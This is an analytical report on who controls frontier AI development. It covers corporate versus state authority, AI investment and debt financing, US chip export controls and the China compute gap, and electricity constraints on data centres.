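# Private and public authority over the development of advanced AI

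## Who decides how advanced AI is developed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, prove theorems, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Building them takes skilled researchers, large datasets and a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure the compute of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and a company's total stock of chips by the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would do the same work.

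In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) points out that private firms now make many of the decisions about which AI models to build, how quickly to build them, what safeguards to include and when to release them. He notes that states keep the power to regulate markets, control strategic supplies and impose costs. The central question in arguments about AI governance is whether governments can still use those powers to change what the companies do.

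### Four decisions and who makes them

A company deciding what to train must first divide its chips between research and training on the one hand and inference, which means running finished models for customers, on the other. Epoch AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research and training the larger share in 2024. OpenAI made this decision without any regulator's involvement.

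How fast a developer can advance depends heavily on how much compute it can get. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI calculates that those four and Meta owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. So even within the private sector no single firm sets the pace, because a developer that wants to go faster needs a cloud company willing to build more capacity.

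Safeguards come largely from rules that each company writes for its own models. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models, and the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, reads it as establishing that Anthropic decides how Claude behaves. Microsoft AI invited six weeks of public comment on a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026, but the code remains the company's own. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, distinguish between the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. They observe that independent evaluators can examine systems and issue warnings but cannot stop them.

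A release decision covers how a model is released as well as when. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025. Developers offered 45 of them through an interface that lets customers use the model without having a copy of it, and withheld the training code for 80. The US government has also lately intervened at the point of release. Chesterman describes its scrutiny of models before release as voluntary, with classified tests. ARI, an American advocacy group, writes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing" releases on criteria it has not specified. Both accounts may be right, since a company can find a formally voluntary procedure very hard to refuse.

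### Private and public authority

Private authority is the power of companies and other private bodies to make decisions or rules that others must live with. In *Private Rules, Public Goods*, published in The Regulatory Review, the political scientist Jessica Green defines it more narrowly as non-state actors making rules or setting standards that other actors in world politics adopt. Green calls this authority delegated when states hand a task to a private body, as they did when they let private firms monitor carbon-offset projects under the Kyoto Protocol. It is entrepreneurial when a private body writes rules on its own initiative and persuades others to follow them, as two non-governmental organisations did with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, now the leading standard for counting a company's emissions.

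AI companies decide how frontier models are developed because they control the computers and employ the researchers. No state delegated these decisions to them, and most of the people a new model affects never agreed to the companies' authority. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) calls this de facto public authority without "the ordinary pathways of public authorization".

Carmakers also make decisions that strangers live with, but they work under binding safety rules written by public bodies, whereas AI developers write many of the rules for their own products. Good conduct by those developers does not answer Abiri's complaint, which is about legitimacy: by what right anyone set a system's objectives, and whether the people living under them accept that right. Abiri distinguishes this from alignment, which concerns whether the system pursues the right objectives safely. Meta's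 Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it cannot explain why Meta should hold such power over public speech.

Public authority is the power of governments, and of bodies created by law or treaty, to make and enforce binding decisions. Breaking a binding rule, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, carries legal penalties, while a company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces none but may lose customers or reputation. Governance is a broader term, which *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) uses to cover mandatory laws, voluntary standards, industry norms and the practices of individual design teams.

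In *Inside Relative Normativity*, Goldmann places the instruments of international institutions on a scale from binding law to documents with no legal force, and finds instruments at almost every point on it. Their wording matters a good deal. Chesterman notes that in a 2024 United Nations text, governments committed to bringing their digital laws into line with human rights law, but only called on technology companies to respect human rights.

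### How research moved into companies

The internet began as ARPANET, a US Defense Department project that carried its first message in 1969. For two decades, federal agencies and publicly funded universities designed the foundations on which private firms later built. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, argues that AI reversed this order. Investors saw its commercial promise early, and technology firms already had the data and the engineers, so they built the foundational models before governments had decided what to require of them. According to Kim, governments therefore lost influence over the technology and could no longer tell where it was going.

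Kim's contrast is a little too simple. The machine-learning models behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, as Chesterman notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026). The public paid for much of the early science, and companies then built the large models.

Model development moved quickly from universities to companies. Academic institutions still released most machine-learning models in 2014, according to an earlier Chesterman essay, *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, in Just Security. By 2022, industry produced all but three of the dozens of significant models in Stanford's index. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6%) to industry, five to companies and universities together, one to academia alone and two to other organisations. OpenAI produced the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11.

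Epoch AI compiles the list behind these figures by hand, choosing models that advance the state of the art, have historical significance or attract many citations, so it doesn't cover every model. "Notable" is also a broader category than "frontier". Industry's share of frontier models is probably higher still, because they need the most compute.

Compute explains much of the shift. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey which found that a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, at one time. About 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 GPUs at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. This compares a whole company with a single researcher, but the gap would remain after any plausible adjustment.

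Epoch AI finds that the computing power of public-sector AI clusters grew 1.8-fold a year while that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold, raising the private share of the total from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The share of new AI PhD graduates who took jobs in industry also rose, from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025).

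OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A little over three years later it adopted a capped-profit structure to raise money for compute and staff. In November 2023 the non-profit's board used its formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not enforce the decision. Altman returned within days, and new directors replaced the board.

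### What states can still do

Chesterman argues that states' authority "no longer maps neatly" onto the places where the important decisions happen, though he does not claim that states have become weak. A government can tax a company, fine it or cut off its chips, but the company knows what its model can do and chooses whether to train a larger one. A few companies in a few countries control compute, cloud services, model development and release. Governments therefore have very unequal influence over these companies, and the US government has influence that most others lack.

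American export controls are Chesterman's main evidence that states still have power. These controls require a licence to supply goods, software or technology to foreigners, and the United States has used them to restrict access to the advanced chips that frontier AI needs. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended them to certain closed models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on chips.

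Chesterman takes this as a sign that state power is contingent. It also suggests that states lack will more than means, since one government made the rule and the next dropped it. In his Just Security essay, Chesterman argues that states are reluctant to regulate because most fear that strict rules will drive innovation elsewhere. He concludes that interest in regulating AI is lowest among those with the most leverage over it and highest among those with the least.

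AI companies acknowledge that governments have capabilities that companies cannot supply. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* names access to classified intelligence, expertise in defence against chemical and biological weapons, and the ability to coordinate with other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* gives the blueprint's publication date as June 2, 2026.

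Companies and states compete with each other, but each also often makes the other stronger. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, define power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable the other's actions and autonomy. They classify these interactions by who acts and whether the state or the company gains or loses, and look for political, economic and technical means in each case.

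| Relationship | Typical means | Case study |
|---|---|---|
| Company weakens state | Resisting orders, threatening to relocate, keeping model details secret | Foreign political interference through Meta's platforms |
| State weakens company | Fines, antitrust suits, export controls, compulsory safety checks | The European Union's digital and AI laws |
| Company strengthens state | Surveillance tools, military systems, economic growth | DeepSeek in China |
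| State strengthens company | Subsidies, light regulation, priority access to chips and energy | US policy under the second Trump administration |

The scheme is useful mainly because it helps readers avoid assuming that all government action on AI restrains the companies. It does not measure anything, as Singh and Reuel concede, and it leaves out later effects, such as a state growing dependent on the surveillance system it bought. A single measure can also belong in two rows. Chip controls, for example, deprive American chipmakers of their Chinese customers but also hold back the Chinese rivals of American AI developers.

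The Meta case is the weakest of the four, since Russian operatives did the interfering and Meta's intentions are unclear. A better example came in early 2026, when Anthropic deliberately tried to limit what a state could do. It asked that its Claude model not make lethal decisions or be used for mass domestic surveillance, and fell out publicly with the US Department of Defense.

### Three claims about investment and government

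The common view that investment will drive AI forward regardless of government combines three claims, and a reader can accept one while rejecting the others.

One claim is that investment in advanced AI would continue without public help such as subsidies, research grants, government contracts, quick access to energy and protection from antitrust suits. Testing this claim means finding out how much of the industry's money, demand and infrastructure depends on governments, and whether private investors would fill the gap if governments withdrew.

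A stronger claim is that investment would continue against public opposition. Evidence that companies can live without subsidies does not support this claim, because withdrawing a grant is a much weaker measure than banning a product or breaking up a firm. The relevant evidence comes from governments that took action against companies. *Silicon Sovereigns* recounts China's campaign between 2020 and 2023, which wiped trillions of dollars off the share value of its technology companies and ended with Alibaba split into six parts. A determined state can evidently hurt its own technology firms, but a fall in share prices does not show that investment fell, and the Chinese case leaves open whether capital would move to another country.

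The last claim is that governments cannot change AI's direction or its safety. The test is whether a rule led companies to build different models, add safeguards or delay a release, compared with what they would otherwise have done. Investment totals are weak evidence of this. Kim gives the example of genetically modified crops. In the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food system, how to assess the risks, and who had to demonstrate safety beforehand, without trying to outpace the biotechnology firms. The industry went on developing within those limits. AI may be harder to steer this way because, as Kim admits, even its developers do not know in advance what a larger model will be able to do. Still, the example shows that investment can flourish while governments shape what it produces.

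The debate has three broad positions. Supporters of private governance point to the companies' technical expertise and inside knowledge. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers who choose to take part. In return, the law would shield those developers from civil liability when customers misuse their models. Supporters of binding public control object that developers can decline to join a voluntary scheme. Abiri wants public law to bind the companies' rulebooks, and ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts private assessors only if government approves them and keeps the authority to act when they fail. Sceptics doubt that anyone can steer AI's development. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, published an essay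 titled "The future of AI is already written", and *Human Agency at Stake* summarises the view as two claims: people discover technologies rather than create them, and nobody controls the path that technology takes. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects this determinism and argues that societies can still advance some technologies ahead of others.

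## How investment drives AI development

Building frontier AI costs more than developers can fund from current sales, so they depend on investors who expect those sales to grow. Expected revenue attracts capital, which pays for chips and data centres. The added compute makes better models possible, and their revenue attracts more capital. People who believe AI will advance whatever governments do are relying largely on this loop.

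### The loop step by step

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and they give a rare view of the full cycle of investment and AI development. Investors paid $93.5 billion for those shares. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion in a private sale, according to Anthropic (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts the company's implied value at about $1.5 trillion, roughly 22 times its annual revenue at the latest quarterly rate. Buyers at that price were paying mostly for future revenue.

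The capital then pays for compute. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent theirs from cloud companies, so their money reaches chipmakers through those companies. In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, Klein (2026) traces most of the extra spending to six manufacturers: Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC.

With more compute, a developer can train a larger model on more data, and its researchers can run more experiments. But each equal gain in a model's accuracy at predicting text tends to take several times as much compute as the one before, so steady progress requires a budget that keeps multiplying unless researchers find more efficient methods. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions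 in compute*). This spending shows how firmly the company believes that compute will improve its models, but it doesn't establish that the next model will earn back its cost.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in late 2025 and more than two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. But quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

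Some investment also returns to the investor as revenue. InterCapital's *meet the father of claude* describes an April 2026 agreement in which Amazon promised to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Part of Amazon's AI revenue may therefore come from its own investment. But Amazon's total investment, including an earlier $8 billion, would cover only about a third of the promised spending, and Anthropic must get the rest from customers or other investors.

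### How much companies are spending

Published totals for capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) differ mainly because analysts count different companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts the four largest American spenders. Klein also includes Oracle and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) covers the same six companies. The research firm TrendForce leaves SpaceX out of this group and adds four Chinese companies, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

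| Count | Companies included | Period | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Third quarter of 2026 | Over $210 billion |
| Fitzgerald | The same four | 2026, from the companies' own guidance | $720–740 billion |
| Klein | The same four, Oracle, SpaceX | Third quarter of 2026, as an annual rate | $1 trillion |
| TrendForce, in EconoTimes | The same four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | 2026, forecast | $957 billion |
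| S&P Global Ratings | The same four, Oracle, SpaceX | By 2027, forecast | Over $1.3 trillion |

None of these totals covers AI alone. Amazon's, for example, also pays for warehouses.

TrendForce forecasts that the nine companies will spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and that their spending will grow a further 60% in 2027. At these rates, their spending would more than triple in two years, from about $465 billion in 2025 to about $1.53 trillion in 2027.

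The forecast has also risen quickly. TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026), published in May, put the figure for the same nine companies at $830 billion, up 79%. That growth rate implies almost the same total for 2025, so the extra $127 billion comes from a higher forecast for 2026, not a change in how spending was counted.

Compute is growing more slowly than these sums suggest, because prices have risen. TrendForce expects shipments of AI servers to grow 32% in 2026 and almost 36% in 2027, far less than spending. Some of the gap is due to newer servers being more powerful, but a good deal is due to a shortage of memory chips. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that memory would account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

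The 68% share for memory deserves some caution. When TrendForce published it, the firm expected total spending to rise by 50% in 2027. For every $100 spent in 2026, $53 would go on things other than memory. In 2027, total spending would rise to $150, but only $48 would go on things other than memory. That is a fall of about 9%, which is hard to reconcile with a one-third increase in servers.

According to Klein, business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings equalled 2.5% of US output in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3% between 2009 and 2024. Companies would have made some of these purchases without AI, so the increase of 1.2 percentage points is a better measure of the AI investment boom than the full 2.5%. American companies also import much of the equipment, and imports do not add to US output.

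### Who pays

For years the large cloud companies built data centres with cash from their other businesses, such as advertising, software and online shopping, but that cash is no longer enough. Jim Fontanelli, an analyst at Arete Research, expects capital spending in 2026 to use nearly all the operating cash flow (the cash ordinary business brings in before any is invested) of Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports his forecast that the four will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their underlying businesses generate. The gap may be wider, because if the forecast covers 2026 to 2028, the companies would spend more than $2.1 trillion even if they only repeated this year's spending.

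Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, was negative in the third quarter of 2026 by $33.5 billion at Amazon, $9.1 billion at Alphabet and $2.1 billion at Meta, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the companies' results. Microsoft's free cash flow was $18.6 billion, partly because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late and it spent less than planned. S&P Global Ratings expects all six companies in its analysis to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and does not expect a recovery until 2029.

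Lenders make up much of the difference. Cloud companies and data-centre developers sold nearly $368 billion of bonds in the first ten months of 2026, more than six times as much as in the same period of 2025, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026). These companies accounted for about a third of the growth in bond sales worldwide.

Other borrowing does not appear as the AI company's own debt. Typically, investors set up a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, that borrows money, buys chips and leases them to a developer, whose rent repays the lenders. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported deal of this kind, worth about $36 billion, in which Anthropic would rent Google-designed chips. The deal had not been publicly confirmed as closed. Broadcom would protect some of the lenders if the chips turned out to be worth less than expected.

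Such deals explain how Anthropic could spend only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 while signing $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. The tenant's promise to pay lets the owners of the buildings and chips finance them (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). Such deals also make the total risk harder to see. The Bank of England estimates the large cloud companies' potential exposure, including commitments that do not count as debt, at just over $4 trillion (reported in EconoTimes, *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026*, 2026).

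### Contracts signed before the revenue exists

Data centres take years to build, so a developer must order capacity long before it knows how much it can sell. In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a company may lose customers to competitors if it orders too little and may be unable to pay if it orders too much. He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten.

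Even so, by September 30, 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure, Nolan reports. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) adds that $70 billion of this falls due within twelve months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion in a later version of its IPO filing. The company expected to incur $451.6 billion of that before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

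The next year's bill is about as large as a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can pay it even if sales stop growing, because it had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit before the share sale. The following years will be harder to pay for, because the commitments up to 2030 average about $106 billion a year. To keep earning two dollars of revenue for each dollar spent on compute, Anthropic would need average revenue of more than $210 billion a year, roughly three times the current rate. That target is modest for a company whose revenue has just grown twelvefold in a year, but it will be demanding if growth keeps slowing.

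Anthropic's customers have promised little in return. Kahn reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to buy only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend.

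Anthropic's net losses make its business look weaker than it is. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second, and blamed the loss mainly on the high price of compute bought on short contracts. Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, because it had borrowed through notes that lenders can exchange for shares. As the notes rose in value, accounting rules required Anthropic to record the increase as a loss, although it paid out no cash. A similar adjustment accounts for $94 billion of the $104 billion that the company lost in the first nine months of the year.

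### Whether the loop can slow down

Commitments on this scale support the view that slowing AI development has become nearly impossible. Tully examined seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion, or 70%, of that total. It must pay for that capacity even if it doesn't use it, so leaving the chips idle would save almost nothing and lose whatever revenue they could earn. The chips also lose value as newer ones arrive. A developer in this position has strong reasons to keep its machines busy and to release models good enough to keep customers paying. Its landlords and their lenders depend on the rent, so they have reason to want the same.

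This argument explains why spending will continue better than it explains why frontier models must keep advancing. Anthropic must pay for the compute it has contracted for, but it can choose how to use it. The company could move chips from training new models to running existing ones and still pay its bills until a rival's better model drew its customers away. Some contracts are also easier to end than their totals suggest. InterCapital reports that either side can end SpaceX's contract with Anthropic, worth $1.25 billion a month, with 90 days' notice. Even a contract with no exit clause depends on the developer having money, since a compute provider owed more than the developer can pay may have to accept less.

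*Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) takes the opposite view about money not yet committed, arguing that credit may determine the pace of AI. Brill runs investment-grade lending in North America for the fund manager Invesco, so the argument stresses the importance of Brill's own profession, but the cash-flow figures support it. Companies that spend more than they earn need new loans every year. If lenders demand higher interest, fewer data centres are worth building, developers get less compute, their models improve more slowly, and investors expect less revenue. Investment then falls further, even without government action.

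Lenders and shareholders have become more wary. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) reports that investors want higher returns for lending to the large technology companies. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on October 29, their largest one-day fall since the company listed. Negative free cash flow and disappointing advertising sales both contributed to the fall. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation was below the $2 trillion some had expected, and OpenAI lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion.

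So far these doubts have affected prices more than companies' plans. The four companies in Fitzgerald's count lowered the top of their combined guidance for 2026 by only $5 billion, because of late deliveries to Microsoft. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. Demand for cloud services is still accelerating at some companies. Microsoft's Azure grew 48% in the year to the third quarter, and Google's cloud business grew 103%. Microsoft also has $677 billion of unfilled commercial orders. However, orders from AI developers are weaker evidence of demand than orders from other businesses, because the developers' ability to pay depends partly on the same investors.

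Whether this investment is a bubble depends on whether companies later earn enough to justify it. 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026) reports that the large cloud companies have added $365 billion of debt since the end of 2024, while their annual earnings have risen by $323 billion. The comparison is reassuring, but it counts earnings before subtracting depreciation, the yearly loss in value of equipment, which is among the largest costs of owning chips that soon become outdated. S&P Global Ratings generally assumes in its models that revenue will accelerate and spending growth will ease in 2028. Lenders would have to finance about two more years of negative cash flow before learning whether that assumption was right.

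If investors lost confidence, orders for new data centres would probably fall long before model development slowed. Builders would finish many of the sites they had already financed, and creditors who took over a failed company's chips would want to rent them out. A surviving developer might even pay less for compute for a while. Development would slow later, when developers needed a much larger training run and nobody had built the capacity for it. This slowdown would happen without any public decision about safeguards, and a developer short of cash could cut safety research along with everything else.

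## What government action has changed in AI investment and progress

Finding out whether governments can also slow or steer AI requires looking at cases where one acted and asking what would have happened otherwise. American limits on selling AI chips to China are the most useful case because they have applied since October 2022 and several groups have tried to measure their effects.

### How chip controls work

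The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods, software and technology that need an export licence. The list includes AI chips that perform above certain levels. A company must apply for a licence before shipping a listed chip to a restricted country, and BIS can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. The requirement still applies after a chip is exported, so a buyer in Malaysia may need a licence to send it on to China. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including those that TSMC makes in Taiwan for Nvidia. The Commerce Department also used export controls in June 2026 against two of Anthropic's models.

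BIS has expanded these controls unevenly, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. The most ambitious version was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted countries into tiers and set licensing terms for each. Industry and allied governments protested. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally removed most of it in November 2026. Because most of its requirements never applied, the rule provides almost no evidence of how worldwide licensing would affect AI.

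### The effect on China's compute

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes fewer and weaker chips than Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the two gaps and estimate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much total compute as Nvidia. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper arguing for tighter controls, also cites 4% for 2026, falling to 2% in 2027.

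Export controls limit Huawei by keeping the most advanced chipmaking machines out of Chinese factories and restricting imports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need close to the processor. China is learning to make this memory itself, but Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these gaps would mean Huawei produces about 1% as much compute as Nvidia.

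The shortage is evident in the size of Chinese data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units to work out how much heat these could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the site held. They estimated Horinger's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The uncertainty is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Only two of the other Chinese sites that Epoch AI reviewed in depth are likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

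Export controls are one of several possible causes. The software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, which is one reason Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. Chinese AI companies also have less revenue and raise less capital than American ones, so they would probably own less compute even without export controls. But if money were the main obstacle, Chinese companies would not be trying so hard to get restricted chips. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge".

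The Council on Foreign Relations estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. This is a projection, and its author favours keeping export controls, but it addresses the right question of how much compute China would have without them.

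### Why Chinese models are still close

Chinese developers trail by months rather than years, despite having so little domestic compute. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap for open-weight models, whose learned numbers anyone can download, by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each one's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

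The 7% and the three months are compatible, partly because Horinger is a single site and so a poor guide to the compute that Chinese developers can use. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in total compute at about nine to one, and Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026).

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Until November 2026, American rules stopped them importing the best Nvidia chips but largely let them use the same chips remotely in data centres in other countries. Avdeev (2026), in the Russian outlet ServerNews, reports an estimate from the South China Morning Post that foreign cloud services gave China the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, about 12 times the computing power of Horinger. By comparison, Epoch AI's figures imply that all the Ascend 910C chips, Huawei's main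 AI product, sold by the end of March equalled about 690,000 H100s.

Chinese developers can also learn from American models through distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have done this on a large scale and against its wishes, and that distillation, loopholes in the chip controls and their own talent kept them close to the frontier. Anthropic competes with these labs and would gain from a crackdown, so its account of how much distillation helped them needs independent support.

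Following takes less compute than leading, but the saving is probably too small to explain the small gap. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer that waited three months would save less than a quarter of the compute, which would offset little of a seven- or nine-to-one disadvantage. Unless methods now improve far faster, Chinese labs must be getting help from somewhere else or using their compute differently. A company with few chips can use most of them for one flagship model and serve fewer customers, in which case its benchmark scores would be stronger than its business.

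The three-month estimate may also understate how far Chinese models trail. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds that open-weight models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to ability on unfamiliar work. Wang estimates that American labs lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. All these estimates except Wang's concern open-weight models, and Anthropic reports that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models to themselves. American labs also have unreleased models, so the true gap at the frontier could be larger or smaller than any of these estimates.

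The controls have therefore had a large effect on where advanced chips go and a much smaller visible effect on the gap between models. This is evidence against the view that a compute advantage translates directly into a lead of the same size. But the controls haven't necessarily failed, since Chinese labs might have drawn level or moved ahead if they had unlimited chips. Anthropic thinks closing the remaining loopholes could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

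### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The US government has now tried to close one of those loopholes with a rule that took effect on November 19. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round the chip controls by using data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

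BIS set a low threshold. The rule applies once a data centre provides Chinese customers with more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute, about 1% of Horinger. BIS scores a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, and the threshold is a total of 12 million. Operators can't avoid the rule by splitting work among several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers later changes of use, such as when a data centre buys chips for local customers and then rents them to a Chinese company.

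The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS considers these countries likely routes for diversion to China. Many American-owned buyers are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks before the rule took effect, so Raschka's three-month gap reflects conditions before the rule. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the gap could widen to nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, gives the same figure, up from a range of three to six months. If they are right, it will be hard to tell which measure widened the gap, because Parekh notes that American officials and AI companies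 acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in the same month. The smuggling and rental measures are public policy, but the companies can restrict access to their own models without any new law.

### Electricity, grid connections and permits

Few governments can make export controls work across borders, but far more have control over land and electricity. A data centre needs planning permission and a grid connection, and usually an environmental permit if it generates its own power. Local councils, utilities and energy regulators make these decisions, often without considering AI policy.

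The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* (2026) projects that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. It attributes about three quarters of the increase to AI facilities. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the agency also found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support, and that developers will not build all of them. The causes include slow grid connections, but the agency also lists shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, so many projects would still wait for parts even if governments approved every application immediately.

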